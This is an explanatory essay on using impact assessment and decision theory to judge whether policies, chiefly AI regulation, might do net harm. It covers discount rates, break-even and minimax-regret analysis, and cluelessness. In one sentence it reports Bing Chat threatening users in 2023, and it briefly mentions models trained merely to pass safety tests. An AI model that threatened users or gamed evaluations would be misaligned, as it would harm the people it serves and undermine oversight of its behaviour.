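Since 1981, American presidents have required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews these analyses, and Circular A-4 sets out how to do them. The Biden administration rewrote the circular in 2023, but a January 2025 executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), required the budget office to bring back the 2003 version. The office withdrew the 2023 text the following month, according to *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025), so agencies in 2026 use the 2003 version.

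The switch matters for policies against distant risks because the two versions use different discount rates, which convert future gains into smaller present values. The 2023 text used 2% a year for most purposes, while the circular now in force requires agencies to use both 3% and 7%, as OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* confirms. Preventing $1 trillion of damage 50 years from now is worth about $372 billion today at 2%, $228 billion at 3% and $34 billion at 7%. A measure that costs $100 billion now would pass at 2% and 3% but fail at 7%, even if everyone agreed about its effects.

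Britain's equivalent is the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising policies and spending. EU officials follow the European Commission's Better Regulation guidelines and the accompanying toolbox. All three governments tell officials to look for harmful side effects and give some advice on effects that nobody can quantify.

| Guidance | Harmful side effects | Effects without a figure |
|---|---|---|
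| US Circular A-4 (2003) | Look for "countervailing risks", and give priority to any that could change the ranking of the main options | If they seem important, work out how large they would have to be to change the result |
| UK Green Book | Count all significant effects on society, including unintended ones | Cost the option with and without the effect, then judge whether it is worth the difference |
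| EU Better Regulation toolbox | Look for indirect and unintended impacts as well as intended ones | Describe them in words |

American courts give this guidance some force. In Michigan v. EPA (2015), the Supreme Court held that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does "significantly more harm than good". Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?*, argue that judges increasingly expect agencies to show that a rule does more good than harm, unless the statute forbids them to consider costs. Both men worked at OIRA under George W. Bush and have long favoured this trend.

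*Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) reports that since January 2025 the White House has directed agencies to cut rules that no statute requires, regardless of the costs and benefits. But a repeal, like a new rule, can do net harm.

### Working through an assessment

Suppose a government wants every developer of frontier AI to pass an outside safety test before releasing a new model. Officials first have to identify the *problem*. It might be that a developer tests too little because it keeps the profits from a release but would bear only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe. Mistakes at this stage can make everything that follows irrelevant. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that authorities in the early days of steam trains worried about passengers suffocating at more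 than 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers.

The next step is to set the *baseline*, which is what developers would do without the rule. If most leading developers already commission outside tests, officials should count only the rule's effects on the others. American agencies have often relied on outdated information about what firms were already doing, which made both the costs and the benefits of new rules look larger than they were.

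Officials then compare *alternatives*, which under Circular A-4 generally means the preferred option, a stricter one and a looser one. This comparison matters more than usual when the sign is unclear. Weak and strict versions of the same rule may have different signs, as they did in the formal model of AI safety standards, so assessing only one version may not show the sign of the others.

Valuing the *effects* is the largest part of the work, and accounting conventions can determine the sign before anyone looks at evidence. In cost-benefit analysis, a payment from one group to another cancels out, because one side's gain equals the other's loss. *Reforming regulation* (Leiserson 2026) gives an example from tax. In 2024 the US Treasury acted against a tax avoidance strategy that some large partnerships used, and expected to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the Trump administration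 moved to reverse one part of the package, its analysis counted $163 million in paperwork savings and no other material effect. The same problem would arise with a windfall clause that made AI firms share their profits. Because the clause's main purpose is a transfer, a conventional analysis would record its administrative costs and little else.

Leaving an effect out of the total is equivalent to valuing it at zero. The essays in *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (Cecot, Coglianese and Dudley, 2026) show how contentious valuation can be even for fine particles in the air, which scientists have studied for decades. Dudley criticises the EPA for not reforming how it calculates the benefits of reducing these particles, while Cecot accuses the administration of giving too little weight to human health.

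The search for *side effects* should cover every plausible way a policy could cause harm. Under a testing requirement, for example, customers might switch to untested foreign models, or developers might learn to train models just to pass the tests. Circular A-4 lets agencies skip formal analysis of minor or highly speculative consequences. That is sensible for a rule on egg farms, but almost every way an AI policy could cause harm is speculative, and one of them may determine whether the policy does more harm than good.

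The last two steps, *uncertainty* analysis and *monitoring*, deal with what officials don't know. Circular A-4 requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more. Monitoring means deciding in advance which data would reveal a failure, and collecting them from the start. For the safety test, officials could record how many models fail, how long releases are delayed and whether customers move to untested rivals. Officials who skip monitoring can't easily make up for it later, because they can't go back and measure conditions before the rule.

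### A sign that turned on one assumption

In February 2026 the EPA repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Its accompanying impact analysis had four scenarios. The standard one used the government's reference forecast for oil, about $75 a barrel, and counted fuel costs over a vehicle's whole life. On those assumptions, the repeal would leave society $180 billion worse off. Tsai (2026), in *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis*, points out that counting only the first 2.5 years of fuel costs turned this loss into a gain of $790 billion, a change of $970 billion from one assumption.

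The EPA justified the shorter period by arguing that car buyers put little value on future fuel savings. Suppose a car saves $100 a year for eight years. At a discount rate of 7%, those savings are worth about $600 today, but many buyers will pay only about $130 extra for them. The agency took this to mean that buyers had already allowed for fuel costs when choosing a car, so losing the standards would cost them little more. But a buyer who undervalues the savings still receives all $600. Tsai adds that the research the agency relied on reached the opposite conclusion, finding that tighter standards made the public $83 billion better off even after accounting for higher prices and lost performance.

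An agency spokeswoman warned against "cherry-picking one projected scenario out of many", the Daily Herald reported. That is generally fair, but the four scenarios weren't equally credible. Several former EPA officials said the one with the $180 billion loss was closest to the agency's usual practice, and Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) separately modelled the cost of the repeal at more than $700 billion. The agency's analysis was still useful because it let outsiders find the assumption that reversed the sign and argue about it.

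### Break-even analysis

Nobody can say with confidence how much a safety test would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. Regulators can instead use *break-even analysis* to calculate how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. The US Department of Homeland Security has often done this for counterterrorism rules, where the number of attacks prevented is equally hard to estimate.

Suppose the test costs $200 million a year and the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. The rule covers its cost if it cuts the yearly probability of catastrophe by at least

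$200 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0002,

or 0.02 percentage points. A fall from 1% to 0.98% would be enough, and so would a fall from 0.1% to 0.08%. Officials don't need to know the probability itself, only whether a change of this size is believable.

This standard may be harder to meet than it looks, because the calculation assumes that the rule lowers the risk. If the rule could also raise the risk by another route, the threshold applies to the net change. For example, the test might cut the yearly probability by 0.05 percentage points by preventing some dangerous releases, but also raise it by driving some customers to untested models.

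| Reduction from testing | Increase from switching | Net change in yearly risk | Net benefit per year, after the $200 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | none | −0.05 points | $300 million |
| 0.05 points | 0.04 points | −0.01 points | −$100 million |
| 0.05 points | 0.06 points | +0.01 points | −$300 million |

In the second row, the rule makes catastrophe less likely, but not by enough to justify its cost. In the third, it makes catastrophe more likely. The testing is equally effective in all three rows, so an analyst who looked only at how many dangerous models it caught would approve the rule in each case.

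Larger disasters make the problem worse. If the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, the break-even threshold falls to 0.0002 percentage points, but the same backfire of 0.01 points now does $10 billion of expected damage a year. A low threshold is therefore weak evidence for a policy aimed at the worst outcomes, because almost any rule can meet it on paper and the direction of the effect matters far more than the rule's cost.

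### How accurate are the forecasts?

The research institute Resources for the Future tested official forecasts in its Regulatory Performance Initiative, which looked back at 34 outcomes of 24 mostly environmental regulations. It counted a forecast as accurate if it came within about 25% of what researchers later observed. By that standard, two of the 26 forecasts for federal rules were accurate, both of them forecasts of benefits. Agencies overestimated costs in six of eight comparisons and underestimated them in the other two. They overestimated benefits in ten of 18 comparisons and underestimated them in six.

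Some estimates missed by far more. The price of biofuel credits, an upper limit on the cost of a US renewable fuel rule, at times exceeded the EPA's estimate by up to 1,400%. But efficiency standards for household appliances led to lower prices than the Department of Energy had expected.

Errors of this size can reverse a close result. If costs could be 50% higher than forecast and benefits 50% lower, forecast benefits have to be at least three times forecast costs (1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3) before anyone can be confident of a net gain.

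The project did not find a whole rule that officials expected to help but that did harm. It could easily have missed one, because few of its studies estimated net benefits, and most looked at costs or a single outcome. Two cases came close. In one, a rule to keep salmonella out of eggs had no detectable effect on illness, so the public may have paid for a rule that did nothing, although a small benefit could have gone undetected.

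The other case was the trading of sulphur dioxide permits between American power stations, part of a programme against acid rain. Trading shifted some emissions from west of the Mississippi to more crowded areas in the east. In 2002, the only year studied, trading caused several billion dollars more health damage than if every station had kept to its own allocation. That counts against unrestricted trading, but not against the limit on total emissions. A programme can be good overall even if one part of it makes things worse, and an assessment that reports only the total effect will not reveal this.

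When it is unclear whether a policy will do net good or harm, errors in predicting behaviour matter more than errors in predicting prices. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and found that for nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in substantially different ways from those the agency had expected. This is often good, since firms may find cheaper methods than officials know about, but unexpected responses can also cause harm. If the EPA couldn't predict how power stations and paper mills would comply, forecasts of how AI developers will respond to a new rule deserve even less trust.

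None of these figures comes from a random sample. Resources for the Future had planned to study entire classes of rules, but the data weren't good enough, so it chose most of its cases through competitions for research proposals. Fraas and colleagues note that studies of past costs concentrate on electricity because government agencies collect detailed data on individual boilers. Industry also has a much stronger incentive to object when an agency underestimates costs than when it overestimates them. Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies plan a rule's later evaluation, including the data needed, when they adopt the rule.

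### What the EU assessed before regulating AI

The European Commission published an impact assessment with its draft AI Act in April 2021. It compared five options: a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, obligations for high-risk AI only, the same obligations plus voluntary codes for other AI, and obligations for all AI. The Commission chose the fourth option. Its internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, had rejected the first draft of the assessment in December 2020 and approved a revised one in March 2021.

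The Commission expected the supplier of a typical high-risk system, worth about €170,000, to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having its compliance verified, a total of about 5% to 9% of the system's value. It described the benefits, such as fewer injuries, less discrimination and greater public trust, mainly in words. That was honest, since nobody had the data to put a monetary value on them, but it meant that the assessment could not establish whether the Act would do more good than harm. A break-even calculation would at least have shown how much harm the Act had to prevent to justify its costs.

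ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they added obligations for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". This left a larger gap in the 2021 assessment, which had not examined these rules. They are the part of the Act most relevant to catastrophe.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the Act before all of it had come into force. The main proposal, which lawmakers negotiated in 2026, was to postpone most obligations for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. This time the Commission accompanied its proposal with a shorter staff paper instead of a full impact assessment, and the paper concentrated on savings for companies and public authorities. But it is also unclear whether a delay does net good or harm, because it leaves people without protection for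 longer while giving technical bodies time to finish the standards that companies need to comply properly. The savings are the easiest effect to count, but counting them doesn't show whether the harm from delayed protection is larger than the benefit from better standards.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser are uneasy about how certain both sides are in the argument over the revision. They think revising rules in light of experience is essential to good regulation. They also reject the idea that governments can simply wait until AI is better understood, because waiting also shapes what happens.

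### Does demanding evidence get in the way of collecting it?

An impact assessment favours effects that somebody has already measured. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that this bias is severe in AI. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023. Past data also cannot show a kind of disaster that has never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. And AI companies pay for much of the research that might count against them. If governments insist on strong evidence before they act, they may never adopt the rules that would produce it.

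Casper and colleagues therefore separate *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how they go about it. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 such measures, including registering frontier models, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the US and the UK had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

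Their main target was a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Casper and colleagues complain that its proposals are vague and that five of its authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. The second complaint is a good reason to read the article sceptically, but it does not refute the argument. The article was also less demanding than the slogan "evidence-based policy" suggests, because it called for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal". It too proposed a registry and incident reporting, although it gave regulators no particular role in them. In 2025 a larger group that included Bommasani argued in *Science* that policy should itself speed up the production of evidence.

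So both sides want more evidence and would ask for less of it when a measure is cheap and easy to undo, but they disagree about which measures those are. Casper and colleagues say that process rules often have no serious drawbacks, and they are probably right about registration, where the likely downside is some unnecessary paperwork. Some object that all 15 measures together would burden developers, and Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised several of the more demanding ones. Others fear that the information will lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

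But process rules can also do harm. America's much-criticised environmental reviews are a process requirement too. One of the 15 measures would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Casper and colleagues hope that this would make developers compete to improve their practices. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A legal duty to document risks would force a company to write something, but its lawyers could still keep the contents to a minimum. Governments could reduce that danger by letting developers report incidents to a regulator in confidence, as airline pilots in many countries already can.

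## How should one decide when a policy has a real chance of doing harm?

An impact assessment can show that one doubtful assumption determines whether a policy does net good or net harm, but someone still has to decide whether to adopt it. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, offers several rules, and they can give opposite answers about the same policy.

Suppose a rule for AI developers would prevent 10 serious accidents if it works, but has a 30% chance of backfiring and causing 15 extra ones. Both accident counts are relative to the baseline, so doing nothing scores zero.

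### Expected value and the break-even point

The most common rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which for the invented policy is

(0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × −15) = 2.5

accidents prevented. That is better than zero, so the government should adopt it. The *break-even probability of harm* is the chance of a backfire at which this figure falls to zero. If *p* is that chance, then

10 × (1 − *p*) = 15 × *p*, so *p* = 10 ÷ 25 = 40%.

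Officials who accept the two outcomes need to know only whether the chance of a backfire is above or below 40%. The threshold depends on how large the possible harm is compared with the possible gain. If a backfire caused 25 extra accidents instead of 15, the threshold would drop to about 29%, and a 30% chance would count against the policy.

Perhaps a few per cent of past measures worsened the outcome they targeted. If a policy has a 3% chance of backfiring, the harm would have to be about 32 times the benefit to cancel out the expected gain. That ratio is far-fetched for most policies, but not for one that might affect the risk of a catastrophe.

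### Finding out first

If officials could learn in advance whether the policy works, they would adopt it when it does and drop it when it doesn't. The expected result would rise to

(0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) = 7,

so the *value of information* is 7 − 2.5 = 4.5 accidents. No study of this policy can be worth more than that.

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose a pilot gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the policy is good or bad, and officials adopt only after a good result. The expected result is then

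(0.7 × 0.8 × 10) + (0.3 × 0.2 × −15) = 4.7,

which makes the pilot worth 2.2. A pilot that is right 60% of the time turns out to be worth nothing at all. A bad result would raise the chance of a backfire from 30% to 39%, still just under the break-even point, so officials would adopt the policy anyway. A study has value only if some result would change the decision.

The policy does no good while we wait for results. If waiting reveals the whole truth, it is still the better choice unless the delay destroys more than about 64% of the benefit, since 7 × (1 − 0.64) is roughly 2.5. With the 80% pilot, the limit is about 39%, assuming the delay doesn't change the size of the possible harm.

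Even a well-run trial may test a different policy from the one officials are considering. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, discusses the Perry Preschool Project, an American experiment in which 67% of the children who received preschool later finished high school, against 49% of those who did not. Under a voluntary programme, the graduation rate could be anywhere from 16% to 100%, not just between 49% and 67%, because the trial does not show which children benefited. At least 67 + 49 − 100 = 16% of children would graduate with or without preschool. If the share is that small, every other child's graduation depends on their family's choice, so everyone graduates if all those families choose correctly and only 16% do if they all choose wrongly. Neither extreme is likely, but a trial of compulsory safety testing would leave similar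 uncertainty about a voluntary scheme.

### Can anyone undo the choice?

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the decision to develop a piece of wilderness, which is permanent, when preserving it would leave the choice open. They showed that if more information will arrive later, a positive expected value is not enough to justify the permanent step, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The expected gain must also exceed the value of being able to decide later, which economists call *option value*. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that spends money it can't recover on a factory gives up the chance to see how the market develops first, so it should often hold back from projects that look mildly profitable.

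Suppose the effects of the hypothetical policy build up evenly over ten years, and that after one year we will know from other countries' experience whether it works.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no possibility of repeal | (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 15) | 2.5 |
| Wait a year, then adopt only if it works | 0.7 × 9 | 6.3 |
| Adopt now and repeal after a year if it backfires | (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 1.5) | 6.55 |

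The odds of harm are the same in every row. If the policy is permanent, waiting is far better. If the government can repeal it, adopting now is slightly better, but only when the chance of repealing a failed policy is above about 94%, and few legislatures are that reliable. An expiry date in the law helps because supporters then have to win a vote to keep the law, though a good law could also lapse because of an unrelated political quarrel.

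Waiting is worthwhile in this example only because evidence arrives from elsewhere. If a government can learn about a policy only by trying it, it will know no more after a year of waiting than it does today.

Doing nothing can also have permanent effects. Once a developer lets anyone download a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it cannot recall the copies. Pindyck later described the same conflict in climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered if warming proves mild, which is a reason to wait, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, which is a reason to act. In the ten-year example, waiting is better than permanent adoption only if the chance of losing the opportunity to act within the year is below about 60%. Option value therefore favours whichever course leaves more choices open, which is often not the status quo.

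### Adopting a policy in part

Unlike expected value, *minimax regret* doesn't require a probability. It means choosing the option whose worst regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between a choice's result and the best result that was available. A government that adopts the invented policy and sees it backfire has a regret of 15, while one that rejects the policy when it would have worked has a regret of 10. Under this rule, the government should reject the policy if the choice is all or nothing.

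But a government may be able to adopt a policy on a smaller scale, for instance by covering only some developers. If the effects shrink in proportion, adopting a fraction *s* of the policy has a regret of 10 × (1 − *s*) if the policy works and 15 × *s* if it backfires. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at *s* = 40%.

| Choice | If it works | If it backfires | Worst regret | Expected value at a 30% chance of harm |
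|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Adopt at 40% scale | +4 | −6 | 6 | +1 |
| Adopt fully | +10 | −15 | 15 | +2.5 |

The 40% scale matches the 40% break-even probability because both solve the same equation. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives a formula for the smallest achievable worst regret, which is the product of the two possible regrets divided by their sum. Here it is (10 × 15) ÷ (10 + 15) = 6. Learning the truth would cut that to zero, so by this measure the information is worth 6 instead of 4.5.

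Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has argued for partial adoption since the 2000s. His starkest example is an imaginary disease, x-pox, that infects everyone and kills all who go untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save either the whole population or no one, while giving each treatment to half the people will save exactly half. Manski thinks a reasonable person could defend either course. The case for splitting is stronger if the infection comes in two waves, because the first wave reveals which treatment works and everyone in the second can have it. *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval* extends this to new medicines, with the share of patients who receive a drug changing as evidence about it comes in.

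Someone who trusts the 30% figure would expect hedging at 40% scale to prevent 1.5 fewer accidents than full adoption. Minimax regret also gives the same 40% whether the chance of a backfire is 1% or 99%, which makes sense only if nobody has a credible estimate of that chance. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that credible estimates are often missing and that analysts hide this behind what he calls "incredible certitude". Much of the argument over AI regulation fits one form of this, "dueling certitudes", in which experts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions and each side presents its own as exact.

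Partial adoption also raises practical problems. It treats similar people or companies differently, a fairness problem that Manski (2025) discusses in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*. It is also impossible for some policies, such as ratifying a treaty. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) notes that assigning a policy at random may be hard, and looks for rules that need less randomisation.

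The most serious difficulty for AI is the assumption that a policy's effects shrink in proportion to its coverage. If a testing rule covers 40% of developers, customers can move to the other 60%, and the partial rule may do harm even though a full one would have done good. The formal model of AI safety standards has the same feature. Partial adoption makes most sense where those not covered by a policy cannot easily take the place of those who are.

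### When the chance of harm is only a range

Experts may not agree that the chance of a backfire is 30%, but they may agree that it is between 20% and 50%. The hypothetical policy's expected value then ranges from +5 at a 20% chance to −2.5 at a 50% chance, and it breaks even at 40%. If the experts' range were 20% to 35%, the expected value would be positive throughout and the government should adopt the policy. Because their range extends past 40%, the government can't decide on expected value alone.

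Some philosophers hold that a range is the right response to weak evidence and that picking a single number from it would be arbitrary. They disagree about what someone with such *imprecise probabilities* may do. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, a paper from 2016, compares three principles:

- Under the *liberal* principle, an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. The government may either adopt or reject.
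- Under the *restrictive* principle, an option is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value at any probability in the range. Adoption fails at 50% and rejection fails at 20%, so the government can do nothing right.
- Under the *supervaluational* principle, it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible.

Greaves thinks the last of these is the most promising account of why such choices feel so uncomfortable, but it doesn't help a minister make one. The liberal principle at least explains how two well-informed legislators can reasonably vote in opposite directions.

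The liberal principle also has a known weakness. A government could adopt the policy, repeal it, and then adopt a version that leads to one more accident in every case. The principle permits each step, yet the government ends up with something plainly worse than the policy it first adopted. The usual defence is that a sensible government remembers its earlier choices and refuses the last step.

A more cautious rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, ranks options by their lowest expected value in the range. It rejects the policy, since −2.5 is worse than zero. With even this rough range of probabilities, however, minimax regret switches from rejecting the policy to adopting it. Compared with someone who knew the true chance, a government that adopts can lose at most 2.5, while one that rejects can lose 5. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*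 (2025) derives the general rule for all-or-nothing choices when the sign of the effect is unclear, which is to adopt if the largest possible average benefit exceeds the largest possible average harm. If partial adoption is possible, the best scale under minimax regret rises from 40% to two-thirds.

A study from a different place or population may not settle the matter. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of this field, describes Stoye's 2012 result for that situation. A government that wants to minimise regret should follow the sign of the estimate if the possible bias is small compared with the study's statistical noise, hedge if the bias could be larger, and ignore the study if the bias could be severe.

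### When one advocate can act alone

All these rules assume a single decision-maker. A law needs many votes, but a single group can launch a boycott or publish a dangerous technical detail. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the action will happen more often than it should, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

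Suppose a campaign has the same possible results as the invented policy but a true backfire chance of 50%, so it does harm on average. Each advocate estimates the chance independently, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and goes ahead if the estimate is below 40%. One advocate alone has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does so is about 50% with four advocates and 82% with ten, even though none of them is selfish or biased. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies this idea to campaigns over the moral status of AI systems, where one organisation could make the subject politically divisive for everyone.

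The curse is worse when nobody can reverse the action. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported about a dozen rabbits into Australia, which had almost no wild ones, saying that a few "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

A veto has the opposite effect. If the true chance of a backfire is 30%, the policy is worth adopting, but with ten veto-holders making errors of the same size, there is an 82% chance that at least one will block it. Armstrong (2016) notes that people who hold a veto should raise their estimate of a project's benefit, just as people who can act alone should lower theirs. Advocates of AI policy may need to lower their estimates when considering a campaign that one enthusiast could start alone, and raise them when considering a treaty that one sceptic could block.

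Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People who could act should share their evidence first. If they still disagree, each should ask how far to trust their own estimate of the project's value if everyone else had judged it a bad idea, and require a larger expected benefit before going ahead. They could also follow the majority view among those able to act. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following February.

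The main objection is that some unilateral acts in history have turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access presumably thought the papers should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the rest, and that someone imagining a vote could include the public in it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* sides with the critics. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the curse arises only if people fail to allow for it, which is true but supports the remedy. The advice is easiest to accept for irreversible acts, because someone who holds back can usually act later.

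### Effects that nobody can foresee

A policy's consequences continue after an evaluation ends. If remote effects are much larger than the ones anybody has estimated, they could change the net effect of every policy discussed so far from good to harmful, or from harmful to good.

Greaves separates a harmless version of this worry from a troubling one. In the harmless version, helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes when some couples conceive and so which children are born. Those children's lives will probably matter more than the help did. Such effects won't neatly cancel out either. If an act had 10,000 unforeseen effects, each adding or subtracting one unit at random, their total would be about 80 units from zero on average. But for every story in which helping leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping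 does. The remote effects therefore add nothing to the *expected* value, and the act is still worth doing. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited (2019)* disputes this distinction and treats even the simple cases as a problem.

The troubling cases, which Greaves calls *complex cluelessness*, lack this symmetry. There are specific reasons to think an act's remote effects will be good, different reasons to think they will be bad, and no agreed way to weigh them. Malaria nets save children's lives, but they may also change the size of the population, and serious people disagree about whether that change would be good. Greaves's everyday examples include large government decisions. Subsidies for American chip-making, on which Muehlhauser changed his mind within a year, would fit.

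In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen argued that if we care about the whole future, the reasonable range of probabilities may be so wide that we can't say whether giving to a malaria charity is better than giving to one that grants the wishes of sick children. The liberal principle would then permit either gift.

Anthony DiGiovanni took the argument further in a series of essays in 2025. Using a range of probabilities still requires being able to list the possible outcomes, but there are many that nobody has thought of, a condition DiGiovanni calls *unawareness*. DiGiovanni (2026) summarizes the argument in *Cluelessness* with three premises. First, to prefer one act to another for the sake of everyone affected, a person needs grounds to expect that an ideally informed version of themselves would assign the preferred act a higher expected value. Second, someone whose picture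 of the consequences is too coarse has no such grounds. Third, everyone's picture of consequences across the whole cosmos is that coarse. These premises imply that impartial concern for the total good gives no reason to prefer any act to any other, although honesty, compassion and other values still can.

The history of the subject gives the last premise some support. Someone unaware of the problem of keeping advanced AI under human control might well have wanted to speed up AI development to prevent other disasters, but taking that one problem into account was enough to make the same policy look harmful on balance.

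Unknown good and bad effects cancel out in the old lady's case, but DiGiovanni argues that a policy's are unlikely to balance exactly, because each newly discovered effect is also evidence about the undiscovered ones. That seems right, but it does not show whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall. Toby Crisford, in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, would set the problem aside and prefer simple, robust arguments to long and fragile ones. This is close to what most policy analysts do, but DiGiovanni asks why simple arguments should be any better at tracking effects nobody has thought of. Dale Dorsey argues more generally, in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (2012), that cluelessness should trouble people who judge acts by their consequences no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in an external world.

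An essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 entries in August 2026 (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that some choices are unjustifiable even under deep uncertainty. The invented policy, with its 20% to 50% range for the chance of harm, illustrates this. Suppose a diluted version would prevent three accidents if it worked and cause seven if it backfired. Full adoption is worse than this version at a 50% chance of harm, and rejection is worse at 20%, so neither is better across the whole range. But a lottery with a 40% chance of full adoption and a 60% chance of rejection is better than the diluted version by one accident on average, whatever the chance of harm. A government therefore has good reason to discard the diluted version, even if it can't tell whether the policy would do more good than harm. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, liked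 the argument but noted that it offers little support for the options that remain, which in this example include both adoption and rejection.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed degrees of preference instead of a yes-or-no answer. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Comparing adoption with rejection gives 1.25 ÷ 3.75, or one-third, which is a mild preference for adoption. A score above one would mean the ranges did not overlap. Clifton objected that nobody knows exactly where such ranges end, which matters because the score would be zero if the highest plausible chance of harm were 60% instead of 50%.

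The other essay in second place defended a version of *bracketing*, basing a decision on the people for whom its effects are clear and leaving out the rest. That would let a government count the likely victims of an AI accident without first forecasting the next million years. DiGiovanni, also a judge, found the approach rigorous but doubted that it would give clear guidance, since even a malaria donation seems to help some future people and harm others. The judges reported that none of the winning essays had significantly changed their minds. Two of the three, DiGiovanni and Mogensen, had published versions of the argument themselves, so the judges' unchanged views are weak evidence that the argument is sound.

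If every remote effect has to count, no one can call any policy robustly good or harmful. Doing nothing also has remote effects, so opponents of a policy can't use this argument against it. In practice, people can only judge a policy robustly good with respect to a stated outcome. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their judgment where they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar situations. Forecasting the number of AI accidents over the next five years comes much closer to meeting those conditions than forecasting the probability of human extinction, so people can be more confident that a policy is robustly good when the outcome is accidents.

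## How can a policy be tested against different futures?

All of these decision rules require an estimate of what a policy would do. For AI policy, that estimate often depends on factors such as how fast AI improves over the next decade and whether the US and China cooperate. Analysts who can't agree on one forecast can still assess a policy in many possible futures and see where it would do harm.

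### Looking for the conditions of failure

The most developed method of this kind is *robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). An analyst using this method starts with a policy and looks for futures in which it fails, whereas a conventional analyst forecasts the future and then looks for the policy that suits it best.

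Analysts and decision-makers first agree on what would count as failure, what options they have and which facts are uncertain. They build a computer model that connects these and use it to test the policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each a different combination of the uncertain facts. Then they look for conditions the failures share, revise the policy to handle those conditions, and test it again. Finally, the decision-makers choose among the versions, knowing what each costs and in which futures it would still fail.

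In a 2010 paper, Lempert and David Groves tested the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to about 800,000 people east of Los Angeles. They tried the plan in 450 futures with different rainfall, imported supplies and costs, and counted it as a failure if water and shortages together cost more than $3.75 billion. It failed in 120 of the futures. The plan did badly when three things coincided: much less rain, a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water, and less rain soaking into the local groundwater. Revised plans, under which the agency would review its supplies every few years and add measures if necessary, failed in far fewer futures.

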